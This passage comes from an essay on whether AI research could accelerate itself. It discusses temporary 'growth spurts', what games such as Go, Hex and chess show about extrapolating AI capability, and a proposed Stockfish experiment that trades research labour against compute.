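Even self-sustaining acceleration could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the compute needed. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to make faster progress on problems whose solutions are easy to check, so research on optimising code could accelerate while other abilities improve slowly.

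### How far the evidence from games reaches

Results from games support short extrapolations when the method stays fixed, like those Jones made for Hex and Zheng and colleagues made for video games. Forecasts of AI capability usually cover several years, during which developers change their methods. In Go, extrapolating the old method's curve would have missed the largest gains.

AlphaGo Zero trained on games against itself, so each improvement fed into its later training. Yet it improved smoothly, so a feedback loop of this kind isn't enough to cause runaway growth. But AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm stayed the same throughout. An AI that does AI research could change the algorithm, which is the possibility that worried Good and Yudkowsky.

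Chess could provide more direct evidence about labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary the researcher time and experimental compute their teams receive, though they note that this would be expensive. Stockfish's developers could run a much cheaper version by having AI agents propose changes to copies of the program. They could vary the numbers of agents and test machines independently, then measure how much Elo each copy gained. The result would show whether more research labour can make up for fewer experiments, though only for Stockfish.
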